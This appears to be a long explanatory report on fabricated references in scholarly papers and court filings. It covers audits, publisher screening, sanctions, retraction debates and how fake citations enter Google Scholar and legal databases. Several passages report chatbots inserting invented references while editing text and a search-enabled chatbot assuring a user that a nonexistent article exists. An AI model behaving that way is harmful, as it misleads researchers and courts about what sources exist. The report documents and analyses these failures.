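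*GhostCite* reports invalid citations in 1.07% of 56,381 papers from AI and security conferences, with an 80.9% increase in 2025. The 1.07% is an average over 2020 to 2025, so it includes years before chatbots and understates the recent level. Naddaf and Quill cite another audit, of four different computer science conferences in 2025, that found altered or untraceable references in 2% to 6% of papers.

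Denny and colleagues checked computing education papers from 2021 to early 2026. They looked up 464 suspicious references and confirmed that only 30 were fabricated, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main American conference, the number of fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers were affected. The numbers are small, but the careful manual checks make them good evidence that the rise is real.

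### An estimate for all scholarly publishing

*Nature*'s news team worked with the company Grounded AI to estimate how many publications are affected across all subjects. Naddaf and Quill report that the company randomly sampled just over 4,000 publications from 2025, with equal numbers for each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its software gave each publication a risk score, based partly on the kinds of mistake that two language models made in 20,000 test papers.

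Journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. For each doubtful reference, they followed the link or DOI, searched the web and looked through the cited journal's archive. In 65 publications, at least one reference cited a work that did not seem to exist. In 22 the references were real, and in 13 the journalists could not tell, for example because the cited articles were supposedly in regional journals in other languages.

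If 65 in 4,000 is typical of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 86,000 to 141,000. The estimate also assumes that five large publishers are representative of all the others. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science expects the true number to be higher, because small publishers have fewer resources for checking. The software also flagged a few hundred more publications as having some risk, but nobody checked them by hand.

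The *Nature* estimate counts publications, so it is not directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 146,932 references. The shares of papers are easier to compare. *Nature*'s 1.6% is about seven times the share Topaz's team found for 2025, but close to the 1.4-point rise in lightly affected PubMed Central papers. The *Nature* analysis covered more subjects, which may account for part of the difference from Topaz's figure. Still, its similarity to the 1.4-point rise gives some support to the view that Topaz's team missed many fabrications by leaving out references without identifiers.

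### Who is more likely to include them

Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing fabricated references with other papers from the same field and time. They counted how much each paper's last author, who in many sciences is the senior member of the team, had published up to 2022. Last authors on the affected papers had published 62% less on arXiv, 63% less on bioRxiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references than those by larger teams.

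Inexperienced researchers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice a fabricated reference. A larger team has more people who might notice one. Younger researchers may also use AI more, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

By 2025, researchers with affected papers were publishing about as much as the comparison group, after their output had grown 1.3 to 3.1 times as much as that group's, depending on the collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI has made it easier for careless or inexperienced researchers to produce many papers. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because people starting their careers in 2022 normally publish more three years later, and the main comparison did not match researchers by career stage.

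Even an author who knows that chatbots invent references can submit a fabricated one by checking the list before the last round of AI editing. Topaz became interested in the subject after using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew the risk and had checked the references, but the journal's editor questioned one, which turned out to be fabricated. The chatbot had added it while editing the text.

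Chatbots may also have supplied some of the genuine references in papers that contain fabricated ones. The genuine references in those papers favored prolific and highly cited researchers more than the references in similar papers did, and the fabricated references have the same bias.

Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where researchers use AI heavily for writing. At EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues found high proportions of affected papers in areas the conference had just introduced, such as AI agents. They suspect these areas have too few qualified reviewers.

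In Topaz's audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 in other types of paper. Reviews usually cite more works, which gives a chatbot more opportunities to invent one, so the risk per reference may be no higher than in other papers. A fabrication in a review can still do more harm, because doctors and people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews to summarize the evidence.

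### Whether a journal's rank protects it

A journal's rank makes a difference mainly at the top and bottom. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by how often their papers become highly cited. The lowest group had a markedly higher fabrication rate than the rest, and the highest group had a markedly lower one. Rates in the eight groups in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24%, with no consistent trend.

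Topaz's team found that one publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals in their data. Topaz told Retraction Watch that fabrications were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers, but would not name them, because a raw comparison ignores differences in the number and type of papers. The audit covered only open-access papers, so it cannot show that subscription journals do better. The *Nature* analysis found no clear differences among its five publishers, each of which had more than five publications with references that the journalists could not validate.

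A conference's selectivity offers limited protection at best against fabricated references. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted to its main track in 2025, yet both audits found fabricated references in accepted papers. Russinovich and colleagues found probable fabrications even in papers that had won awards.

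## Journals and conferences: screening before publication and correction after

Publishers make authors responsible for their own reference lists. *Generative AI Tools*, the AI policy of the British physics publisher IOP Publishing, requires authors to check every cited source against the original to confirm that it exists and that they have represented it accurately. Authors may use AI to format or check a reference list, but not to generate one. But Naddaf and Quill point out that a chatbot may reword references, change DOIs or add invented sources when formatting a list.

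Most publishers also require authors to disclose AI use, but editors cannot rely on disclosures to decide which reference lists to check. *What's changing in AI & research integrity* (Culurgioni, 2026) mentions an analysis of BMJ Group journals in which only 5.7% of authors disclosed any AI use, even where the journals required it. Some of the others had presumably used none, but Culurgioni, who leads a Springer Nature team that looks for problem submissions, finds the gap between use and disclosure hard to ignore.

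### Software that screens submissions

Editors or office staff are usually the first people at a journal to see a manuscript, and they can reject it without sending it to reviewers. At some large publishers, a program checks it before they do.

Frontiers, a Swiss open-access publisher, runs every submission through a system called AIRA. The company's *Getting to know AIRA* (2025) describes more than 40 checks that take under two minutes, after which people decide what to do about any problems. Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's screening covers fabricated, irrelevant and retracted references. About 5% of manuscripts show a possible problem with their references, but some of those turn out to be fine, so the 5% is not a fabrication rate.

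*New research integrity AI tool added to Springer Nature's growing portfolio* (2025) announced a program that looks for irrelevant references in submissions to almost all the company's journals and books. If it finds several, staff examine the manuscript. This check can easily miss fabricated references, because chatbots generate fake titles that suit the topic. In June 2026, Culurgioni wrote that the company was extending the program to references it could not verify, once a manuscript exceeded a certain threshold. Staff still review the results because some may be false alarms.

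IOP screens submissions to all its own journals with software called Alchemist Review. When the software flags a reference, people check whether the cited work exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the pattern suggests carelessness or manipulation (Eggleton, 2026, *Citation manipulation is on the rise. Here's how we're tackling it*).

In May 2026, Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the non-profit open-access publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS was still "exploring options" for screening references across all its journals.

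Spokespeople for Elsevier, Wiley, Sage, Springer Nature and Taylor & Francis told *Nature* that the publishers check references during screening and editing. Elsevier and Wiley have given little detail, so this could mean looking up every source or only correcting the format. *Nature*'s analysis suggests that the checks miss some fabrications.

### An editor who checks by hand

Alison Johnston, a political scientist at Oregon State University, is co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, a Taylor & Francis journal. Naddaf and Quill report that in January 2026 she rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions because of fake references. She had not checked for them before 2025.

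Johnston starts with iThenticate, a program that compares manuscripts with published text to detect plagiarism. A reference to a real work that other papers have cited should closely match entries in their bibliographies, but a chimeric reference may match only in part. Johnston looks for partial or unusual matches and investigates each one herself.

The second step is essential because a misspelled reference can also produce a partial match, and a genuine work that nobody else has cited may produce none. Since Johnston confirms each problem before rejecting a paper, she should wrongly reject fewer papers than a program acting alone. She could still miss fabrications that don't look suspicious in iThenticate's results.

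Her figure covers one journal in one month and is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 17% to 34%. It is also much higher than the 5% of manuscripts that Frontiers flags, perhaps because fabrication is common in the social sciences, or because Johnston searches more thoroughly.

ICLR had GPTZero screen more than 700,000 citations in papers submitted to its 2026 conference. The company flagged 9,000, or 1.3%, for people to check. The program chairs told *Nature* that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. They said they rejected any manuscript with confirmed fabrications, but would not say how many they rejected.

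### Peer review and copy-editing

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's methods and conclusions are sound. They may notice an odd reference in their own specialty, but fabricated references often look familiar because they credit well-known researchers. Denny and colleagues argue that nobody should expect reviewers to audit every reference, because plausible ones take too much searching to check. Denny and colleagues suggest that conferences and journals make targeted checks of high-risk cases instead. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions, and their results suggest that review removes few fabrications from the papers that journals accept.

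After acceptance, copy-editors and typesetters go through the references one at a time, mainly to correct the format and add links. This is a good opportunity to catch fabrications, because a reference with no matching record should prompt them to query the author. However, software that attaches the closest match can give a fabricated reference a real paper's identifier, making the reference look more trustworthy in print than it did in the manuscript.

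Some publishers put accepted manuscripts online before copy-editing. IOP Publishing treats a fabricated reference found in such a manuscript as one discovered after publication, so it may retract the paper even if a copy-editor finds it before the final version appears.

### What happens to the authors

Publishers and conferences respond to fabricated references in submissions with anything from a query to a ban.

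| Where the paper was submitted | Likely response |
|---|---|
| Wiley | A request for clarification if the problem is minor |
| Taylor & Francis | Return to the authors, or rejection if more than a small share of references are affected or they undermine the paper |
| Sage | Rejection, or revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Springer Nature | Withdrawal of the submission |
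| IOP Publishing | Usually rejection, possibly with further sanctions |
| *ACM Transactions on Computing Education* | Possible rejection without review |
| ICLR | Rejection |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejection and a ban on resubmitting the work |
| arXiv | A one-year ban on submissions |

Johnston's journal belongs to Taylor & Francis but is stricter than the publisher's general practice, so authors may be allowed to correct a paper at one of its journals but not at another. Her ban applies only to that work at that journal. The authors can replace the references and submit it elsewhere, and the next editor may never hear about the first version. Eggleton wants publishers to share information about offenders, which would alert other editors but would also mean that a mistaken accusation harms authors at more journals.

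ArXiv's ban applies to the author instead of the paper. According to Tay, it requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the author failed to check text from a language model. This evidence can include fabricated references, a chatbot's comments left in the manuscript, or placeholder data never replaced with real results. The high standard of proof protects honest authors, but moderators do not systematically check references, so the ban depends on somebody noticing the problem.

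IOP exempts typing errors in references to real papers and mix-ups between two existing papers. This is sensible because people made both mistakes long before chatbots. But a fabricated reference that combines details from real papers can look just like a mix-up, so editors may have to ask the author or check the rest of the list for similar problems to tell whether the exemption applies.

Denny and colleagues note that the penalties in ACM's policy can also include retracting a published paper when an author's use of AI has damaged the integrity of its content.

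### Who notices after publication

After a paper is published, its readers and the people it cites often check its references. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from a Google Scholar alert that the *International Dental Journal* had published a paper citing him. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. He reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a site where people comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March.

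One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had checked them all, but that this "corrupted citation" had slipped in during drafting. He said it did not affect the conclusions.

Volunteers search more systematically. Michał Wójcik, a neuroscientist in Berlin, runs programs that look for mismatched details in references sampled from Crossref. He has checked and reported more than 500 papers with faulty DOIs, although a genuine reference can also have a faulty DOI.

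Researchers credited with a nonexistent paper may never find out unless somebody tells them. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a fabricated citation involving her work.

Journals can be slow to respond to reports of fabricated references. In November 2025 a Springer Nature journal, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, published a paper criticizing PubPeer. PubPeer users soon found five references that did not seem to exist, and one reference credited a *Nature* article to Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, who had not written it. An author explains in Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* that he had asked ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. The journal still had not updated the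 paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026).

Most affected papers in Topaz's audit had received no response either. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* puts the share without any publisher action at 98.4%, which means publishers had acted on about 45 of the 2,810 papers. Some of the other papers were only weeks old when the audit ended in February 2026, and many publishers may not have known about the references, so the figure does not show that publishers had refused to act.

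Topaz's team recommend that publishers screen the papers they have already published. They also want indexes to attach warnings to the records of affected papers, so that the warnings appear wherever the references do. Finally, they recommend that research-integrity databases add a category for fabricated references, which would make it possible to count the cases publishers have dealt with.

### The article with 12 nonexistent references

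*From Surgery to Strength* (2025), an article in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, discusses mental health care after an ileostomy, a type of bowel surgery. A psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England could not find two of its recent references and asked the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, about them. Waite found different articles in the journal issues where the two papers should have been, then searched for all the article's references. In March 2026 Retraction Watch reported that 12 of the 14 did not exist.

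The article's only author, a psychologist in San Francisco, said she had submitted the wrong draft. She said she had worked on the article for five years and kept her sources in a reference manager, but AI tools had added invented references each time she refined the text. She deleted some and kept others to verify later, in case they were real but hard to find. She also said that a severe brain injury affects her planning and attention to detail, which she offered as context and not as an excuse.

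She then sent Retraction Watch a replacement list of 21 sources, of which its reporters could verify only four. The PDFs she attached included real articles, but most did not match the list. A third list had 25 references, all of which appeared to be real. She did not explain the discrepancies but said that only the references had changed, not any of the article's claims.

The second list weakens her explanation, because an author with a correct list in a reference manager could presumably have sent that first. The third list does not show that the article is reliable. Its 25 sources exist, but the journal would still need to check whether they support claims that originally appeared with different references.

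Springer Nature said in March that it was investigating. The author said the journal had told her it was taking steps to correct the error. Neither the publisher nor the journal appears to have announced an outcome.

### Whether to correct or retract

Journals can correct a paper and leave it in the literature, or retract it to warn readers not to rely on it. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper with a fabricated reference. In a commentary published with Topaz's audit in *The Lancet* and summarized by Retraction Watch, they reason that authors accept responsibility for everything in a paper, and they expect retractions to make other authors check their references more carefully.

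David Resnik, a research ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, would decide whether to retract a paper based on how much its results depend on the fabricated reference. Topaz similarly would retract a paper if fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and gives the surgical paper with 18 fabricated references as an example. If one or two are incidental, he thinks a public correction may be more proportionate.

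About 2,560 of the papers in Topaz's audit had only one or two fabricated references, and Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting them all. Nobody knows how many retractions Resnik's test would require. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, criticized the audit for not separating the references that a paper's findings depend on from the rest.

Authors cannot have read a source that does not exist, so a fabricated reference casts doubt on how they handled the others. This is a reasonable argument for an automatic rule, but a single fabrication is weak evidence that they mishandled the rest, because a chatbot can insert it after they have read and checked their real sources, as happened to Topaz himself. That explanation is much less plausible when 12 of 14 references are false, so the number of fabrications matters as well as their role in the paper's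 argument.

The deterrent effect of automatic retraction is also uncertain. Few authors would fear it while publishers act on so few papers, so faster investigation might deter more carelessness than a harsher penalty.

Publishers take the authors' explanation into account. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document where an error came from, such as a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. In those cases, the publisher corrects the paper. More often, Graf said, such references reflect broader problems with the content.

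In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on attacks on academic freedom that the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* had published in May. Retraction Watch had found that at least nine of its 31 references did not exist or listed the wrong journal or authors. The journal's two editors and its deputy editor had written the editorial. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026), the publisher asked them for details to verify the references, but their answers did not resolve its concerns. An independent check would have been especially useful because the people who would normally screen a submission had written this one.

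Cabanac wants journals to promptly publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while an investigation continues, and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper. Hosseini argues that even a fabricated reference that doesn't affect the findings requires a public correction. If a journal quietly replaced the reference, readers would not know that the paper had contained a fabricated one.

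### Carelessness or misconduct

PLOS may reject or retract papers that break its AI policy, but Hoch told Retraction Watch that it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct. She said misconduct involves intent, which the author's institution has to judge. A publisher can see the manuscript and ask for an explanation, but an institution can usually also examine drafts, files and colleagues' accounts.

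Resnik and Hosseini argue more narrowly that citing nonexistent works is data fabrication, and therefore misconduct, when the references serve as data and directly support a study's findings. References can serve as data in a literature review or a study of citation patterns. An invented reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would not meet that test.

Intent is hard to prove, and Eggleton remarks that "every questioned author pleads a 'carelessness' defence". She points to 2025 guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers. Under this guidance, retraction is appropriate when peer review or publication has been compromised, for example by fake reviewers, paper mills or citation manipulation.

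Citation manipulation usually means placing references to raise somebody's citation count, so the provision fits a paper mill that sells citations better than an author who failed to check a chatbot's output. IOP's policy gives a clearer basis for retracting a careless author's paper. It allows retraction when the publisher has lost confidence in the work, and an editor can reach that conclusion without deciding what the author intended.

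### What checking every submission means for honest authors

Topaz's team also recommend that publishers verify references automatically before peer review. This would spare reviewers from reading papers the journal will reject and catch fabrications while they are still easy to remove. The main objection is that when fabrications are rare, even an accurate checker can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

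The effect on authors is larger than the error rate per reference suggests. İlter's corrected program wrongly flagged about 0.5% of genuine references. If errors strike at random, a flawless manuscript with 40 references has this chance of at least one false alarm:

1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

A journal that rejected every flagged manuscript would turn away nearly one in five honest submissions of that length. Requiring at least three flags, similar to Springer Nature's threshold, would reduce the share to about 0.1%. But most of the affected papers in Topaz's audit had fewer than three known fabrications, so this threshold would miss them unless false alarms brought their total to three.

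Errors are more likely with some references than others. Graf told Retraction Watch that simple tools are unreliable because authors format references in many ways and often omit DOIs. Works in regional journals or in languages other than English are also harder to confirm. Someone who cites many such works may receive several false flags at once, so a threshold based on the number of flags would protect that author least.

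These problems are a strong argument against rejecting papers automatically, but a weaker one against checking them automatically. Denny and colleagues propose that a program show people the suspicious references, explain why it flagged them and return the results to the authors before peer review. An author who has read a source can usually send a link or a copy within minutes. Editors would need to compare any copy with the publisher's record, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of their nonexistent cases.

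A query has its own disadvantage, because it shows careless authors which references to replace, and they may substitute real works they have not read. Asking for an explanation as well as a new list would help an editor decide whether to continue, particularly if several references were false. An editor who suspects the authors have just swapped in other titles would then have to check whether the new sources support the text.

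Publishers and conferences have released too little information to show how often their screening harms honest authors. Frontiers does not say what share of its flagged manuscripts had real problems, and ICLR will not say how many it rejected. To weigh that harm against the fabrications caught, researchers would need to know how many manuscripts each system flagged, how many of those had a fabrication that a person confirmed, and how many rejections authors successfully challenged.

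## Fabricated references inside search engines and legal databases

When a journal publishes a paper with a fabricated reference, the reference enters the search engines people use to check whether works exist. Someone who looks up the invented title may then find a record of it.

### How an invented title gets a record

Google Scholar and similar indexes count how often scholars cite each work. According to Tay, an index collects scholarly works, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches. A fabricated reference should match nothing, and indexes handle unmatched references differently.

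Google Scholar can create an entry for a work it has never had, using the title, authors and year given in papers that cite it. These entries have "[CITATION]" in front of the title and usually no link or abstract. They still have a citation count, which can rise when another paper repeats the reference.

Citation-only entries are useful for real works that Google Scholar cannot reach, such as those that exist only in print. Tay has several such entries for blog posts that scholars have cited. A citation-only entry therefore does not prove that a work is fabricated. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates one only after several papers cite the same title, but Zhao and colleagues assumed when designing their audit that a single paper can be enough.

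OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references that match a work they hold, so a program that searches Crossref and OpenAlex, as İlter's does, should not mistake a citation-only entry for a publication. However, an index with loose matching rules can attach a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title. The real paper then gains a false citation, and the fabricated reference appears to point to an existing work.

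### Cabanac's false *Nature* article

Guillaume Cabanac found a false reference to his own work through a Google Scholar alert. *Prompt-Driven ChatGPT Carbon Calculator for Dental Practices* (Duane, Ashley and Larkin, 2026) cited "Tortured phrases: a dubious writing style emerging in science" as a 2021 *Nature* article by Cabanac and two colleagues. The real work is an arXiv preprint with the same title and a subtitle. A publication list at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, describes the preprint as "Featured in Nature", which may be how the wrong journal got into the reference.

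A search for the title would find the preprint, so the problem shows only in the journal and the DOI. Zhao and colleagues' program would have accepted the reference because it allows a cited title to omit the end of the real one. Google Scholar had probably also matched the reference to the preprint, since it alerted Cabanac that somebody had cited one of his publications.

Naddaf and Quill name only one paper that contained the false reference, and no other paper is known to have repeated it. Cabanac could report the error because the reference credited a real person who receives alerts. Nobody receives an alert for an invented author, and Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than other cited authors to match a real researcher's profile.

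### An invented article with 43 citations

A fabricated article credited to Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, spread much further. Williamson describes the case in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). In December 2025, a journal he edits received a manuscript citing "Education governance and datafication", which he had supposedly published in the *European Educational Research Journal* in 2021. A web search returned the same title, but with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author, a different journal and a 2022 date. Williamson has published in the first journal and has written with Piattoeva, but neither article exists.

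Tay found a citation-only entry, with 43 citations, for the article credited to both of them. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so people may have caused some of these errors by copying carelessly or confusing two papers. But the citing papers came from very poor sources, and Tay doubts that their dates are right. The versions Williamson quotes are dated 2021 and 2022, so a paper from 2019 could not have cited either.

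Even 43 citations are weak evidence that a work exists, because authors often copy references from each other. Tay mentions a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

Some journal websites can make a fabricated reference look more convincing by adding a link to the reader's library. Clicking it opens what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request the item. Tay warns that this happens even for works that do not exist, so some interlibrary loan requests may begin this way.

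Other links do not lead to the cited work. The retracted editorial on academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* had Google Scholar links beside its references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* reports that many opened a notice that Google Scholar could not find the article, while others led to articles by different authors. A reader who did not click the links could easily have assumed that the works existed.

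### What the growth in Google Scholar shows

Zhao and colleagues measured how common this problem is. They started with references that matched no paper in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or Google Scholar, then counted those that Google Scholar still listed as citation-only entries or whose exact titles appeared in another paper. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied.

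The total includes some real works that no index holds, as well as fabrications. The timing suggests that fabrications caused much of the increase, which coincided with the rise in fabricated references overall. The increase shows that more unverifiable titles are entering Google Scholar, but not necessarily that authors are copying them from one another, because a title counted even if Google Scholar had found only one mention of it. Nobody has measured how often readers accept such an entry as proof that the work exists and cite it.

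The audit's method may also miss fabrications that have spread. Zhao, Wang and colleagues write in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that a reference counted as real if its citation-only entry had at least three citations, or if at least three Google Scholar records contained its exact title. Requiring three stopped a fabrication from passing just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that introduced it. The rule also let in real books and articles that the indexes lacked. But the fabricated "Education governance and datafication", with 43 citations, would have passed too.

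The team repeated the analysis with a minimum of two citations and found similar trends. Every version still accepted a title as real if enough papers had cited it, so these tests cannot measure how many widely cited fabrications the audit missed. The audit therefore probably underestimates the number of fabricated references somewhat.

### Chatbots that find the false record

A chatbot with web search, like a hurried reader, can mistake a citation for proof that an article exists. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the article credited to Williamson and Piattoeva. It replied that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page that cited it. The paid version sometimes recognized the article as fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.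 Tay informally tested only one title, on a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so the test shows that the error can happen but not how often.

AI research tools such as Elicit and Consensus are less exposed to fabricated references, because they search curated indexes instead of the whole web. Tay also describes a design that stops a model from inventing bibliographic details. The database gives every retrieved passage an identifier, and the model cites the passage using only that identifier. A separate program checks that the identifier belongs to a retrieved document, then replaces it with the stored reference. The model can still misrepresent what the document says.

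### Whether future models will learn the false entries

Zhao and colleagues also fear a slower feedback loop in which future language models could repeat today's fabricated references, because developers often train models on the same open-access papers that the team audited. The team did not test this.

Tay doubts that models often repeat false references from their training text, because each one is a tiny fraction of that text. A model is likely to reproduce a reference only if it appeared very often in training, and even a reference cited 43 times falls far below that level. Most fabrications probably appear only once or twice.

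To find out, Tay suggests checking whether models produce known false references from before ChatGPT more often than would be predicted from how often those references appear in the literature. Researchers would have to switch off web search, or they could not tell whether the model had learned a reference or just looked it up. The risk from search has at least one documented example, while the risk from training is still a hypothesis.

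### How false cases enter legal databases

Court opinions can spread false citations even when judges identify them as false. A judge who penalizes a lawyer for citing invented cases often has to name them, and legal databases then publish the opinion. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel discussed the invented decisions by name and attached the text of "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", with a watermark warning readers not to cite it.

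UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis then both loaded the full text of the fake "Varghese" decision along with the opinion, and linked the citations inside it, which were to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had removed the text, added warnings and inserted the decision as an image, so readers could still see it but could no longer follow its citations.

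Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of opinions that discuss false citations. In its notice, Westlaw describes these as "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and explains that they are not attributable to the court and have no links. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a new notice about "unverifiable citations that may be invalid", marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark. Lexis also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it, such as an invented case or a false quotation.

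The two databases had marked different numbers of opinions by June 5, 2026, when those in Lexis still carried an older notice.

| | Westlaw | Lexis |
|---|---|---|
| Federal opinions | 645 | 673 |
| State or territorial opinions | 152 | 216 |
| Total | 797 | 889 |

The difference may come partly from which opinions each company publishes, but some opinions could have a warning in one database and none in the other. Charlotin's database listed 1,058 American cases at about the same time. It may include orders that neither company carries, so the gap does not show that at least 169 opinions lacked a needed warning.

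### What a hurried reader can miss

Westlaw's notice can take a day or two to appear. Even then, a reader who goes straight to the middle of an opinion may miss the notice at the top. The notice also covers the whole opinion, which usually cites real cases too, so the reader still has to work out which citations are false. A copy downloaded from the court has no publisher's notice.

A missing link does not reliably show that a case is fake, because the databases lack some real decisions. Working links can also mislead, as UNC Law Library reports that both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real decision with the same reporter citation. Lexis intends its new system to prevent this. LexisNexis (2025) said that Shepard's, its service for checking how later courts have treated a case, focuses on not linking unverified citations.

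The notices offer the least protection when a judge has unknowingly relied on a false case. Editors can easily recognize an opinion that discusses fabricated citations, but an order like the one in the California dog custody dispute cites fabricated cases as ordinary authority. Editors would have little reason to add a warning until somebody exposed the error.

Automated checkers could also mistake a court's criticism for confirmation. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 correctly accepted *Walters v. Benedict College* as real because it found a court document citing the case. A checker that used the same method on the fabricated "Varghese" case would find *Mata*, and would have to read why Judge Castel mentioned "Varghese" before deciding whether it existed.

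"Varghese" does not appear to have misled any court since *Mata*. UNC Law Library found that other courts had cited *Mata* 265 times according to Westlaw and 289 times according to Lexis, but only one, the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, had cited "Varghese", and it did so as an example of a fabricated case. This is encouraging, but "Varghese" is the most famous fake case in American law, and the count covers court opinions, not lawyers' briefs. An obscure fake case is more likely to fool somebody if it appears in an order with no warning that it is fake.

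#### Leaving the name out

A court can keep a false citation out of legal databases by not publishing it. In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia* (2025), a litigant asked a judge to withdraw from her appeal and cited an earlier case in which the judge had supposedly refused to do so. The Federal Court of Australia found that the case did not exist and that its citation belonged to an unrelated matter. It suspected that a language model had invented the case, and removed the name and citation from its published reasons so that AI systems would not spread them.

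Redaction makes it harder for other lawyers to recognize the same fake case and for the public to check the court's finding. The first problem is probably small, since chatbots rarely give different people the same fabricated citation. The second matters more when a court punishes a lawyer, because readers need to see what the lawyer did. Redaction therefore suits a passing reference, as in *Luck*, better than a ruling on sanctions.

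### Which records still show that a work exists

A record is good evidence that a work exists if whoever made the record had the work itself, but weak evidence if they had only a reference to it.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The publisher or the court | The work exists, and a reader can check what it says |
| Contents page of the issue | The publisher | The article appeared in that issue |
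| Docket | The court that heard the case | The case exists, and the court issued a decision on that date |
| Citation-only entry | Other papers' reference lists | Somebody cited the title |
| Mention in a paper or opinion | The citing author or judge | Somebody cited the work, perhaps to expose it as fake |

The full text is the strongest evidence that a cited work exists, but it has to come from the publisher, the court or a database that obtained it from them. A copy from the person who cited the work is not enough, as the invented opinions in *Mata* showed.

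A docket helps verify a citation only if the parties, court and date all match, because a fabricated decision can carry a real case's docket number, as "Petersen v. Iran Air" did. For an older decision without an online docket, the printed law report serves the same purpose.

Even Westlaw and Lexis lack some American opinions, as Liu and colleagues note, so a reader who finds none of these records may have to ask the court before concluding that a decision is fabricated. A work that the reader does find may still be untrustworthy. Tay notes that a paper can have a DOI and full text and still be entirely AI-generated, with fabricated references of its own.

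## Who does the checking, what it costs and why people skip it

Librarians, judges and editors search for a doubtful reference in much the same way. Libraries, courts and journals differ more in why anyone checks, who pays for the search and what happens afterwards.

| | Libraries and archives | Courts | Journals and conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a check | A reader asks for the item | An opponent or judge cannot find a case | A program flags a reference, or an editor or reader becomes suspicious |
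| Who performs it | Reference and interlibrary loan staff | Opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges | Editors and office staff, then volunteers after publication |
| Who pays | The library | The opponent and the court, unless a judge makes the filer pay | The publisher, plus unpaid reviewers and volunteers |
| What counts as proof | A failed search where the item should be, which is rarely conclusive for archives | No such decision in the law reports or court records | No record in the indexes or the cited journal, and no source from the author |
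| What happens to the person responsible | Usually nothing | A warning, fine, costs order, removal from the case or professional discipline | A query, rejection, correction, retraction or ban, but often nothing after publication |
| Whether anyone counts the misses | No | No, since Charlotin's database covers only errors that courts noticed | Outside researchers estimate them |

### What makes someone look

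Librarians have to find an item before they can supply it, so checking that it exists is part of their job. But they check only what readers ask for, so they miss a fabricated article if a student cites it without trying to read it.

In court, the opposing side gains from finding a false citation and can act quickly. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a Delaware Court of Chancery case, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out in their reply that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

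A judge may learn of false citations much later than the opposing party does. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, Overstock attached a table of Lexos's false citations to its reply. Nothing on the docket indicated possible misconduct, so the judge discovered the problem only months later, when she took up the motions.

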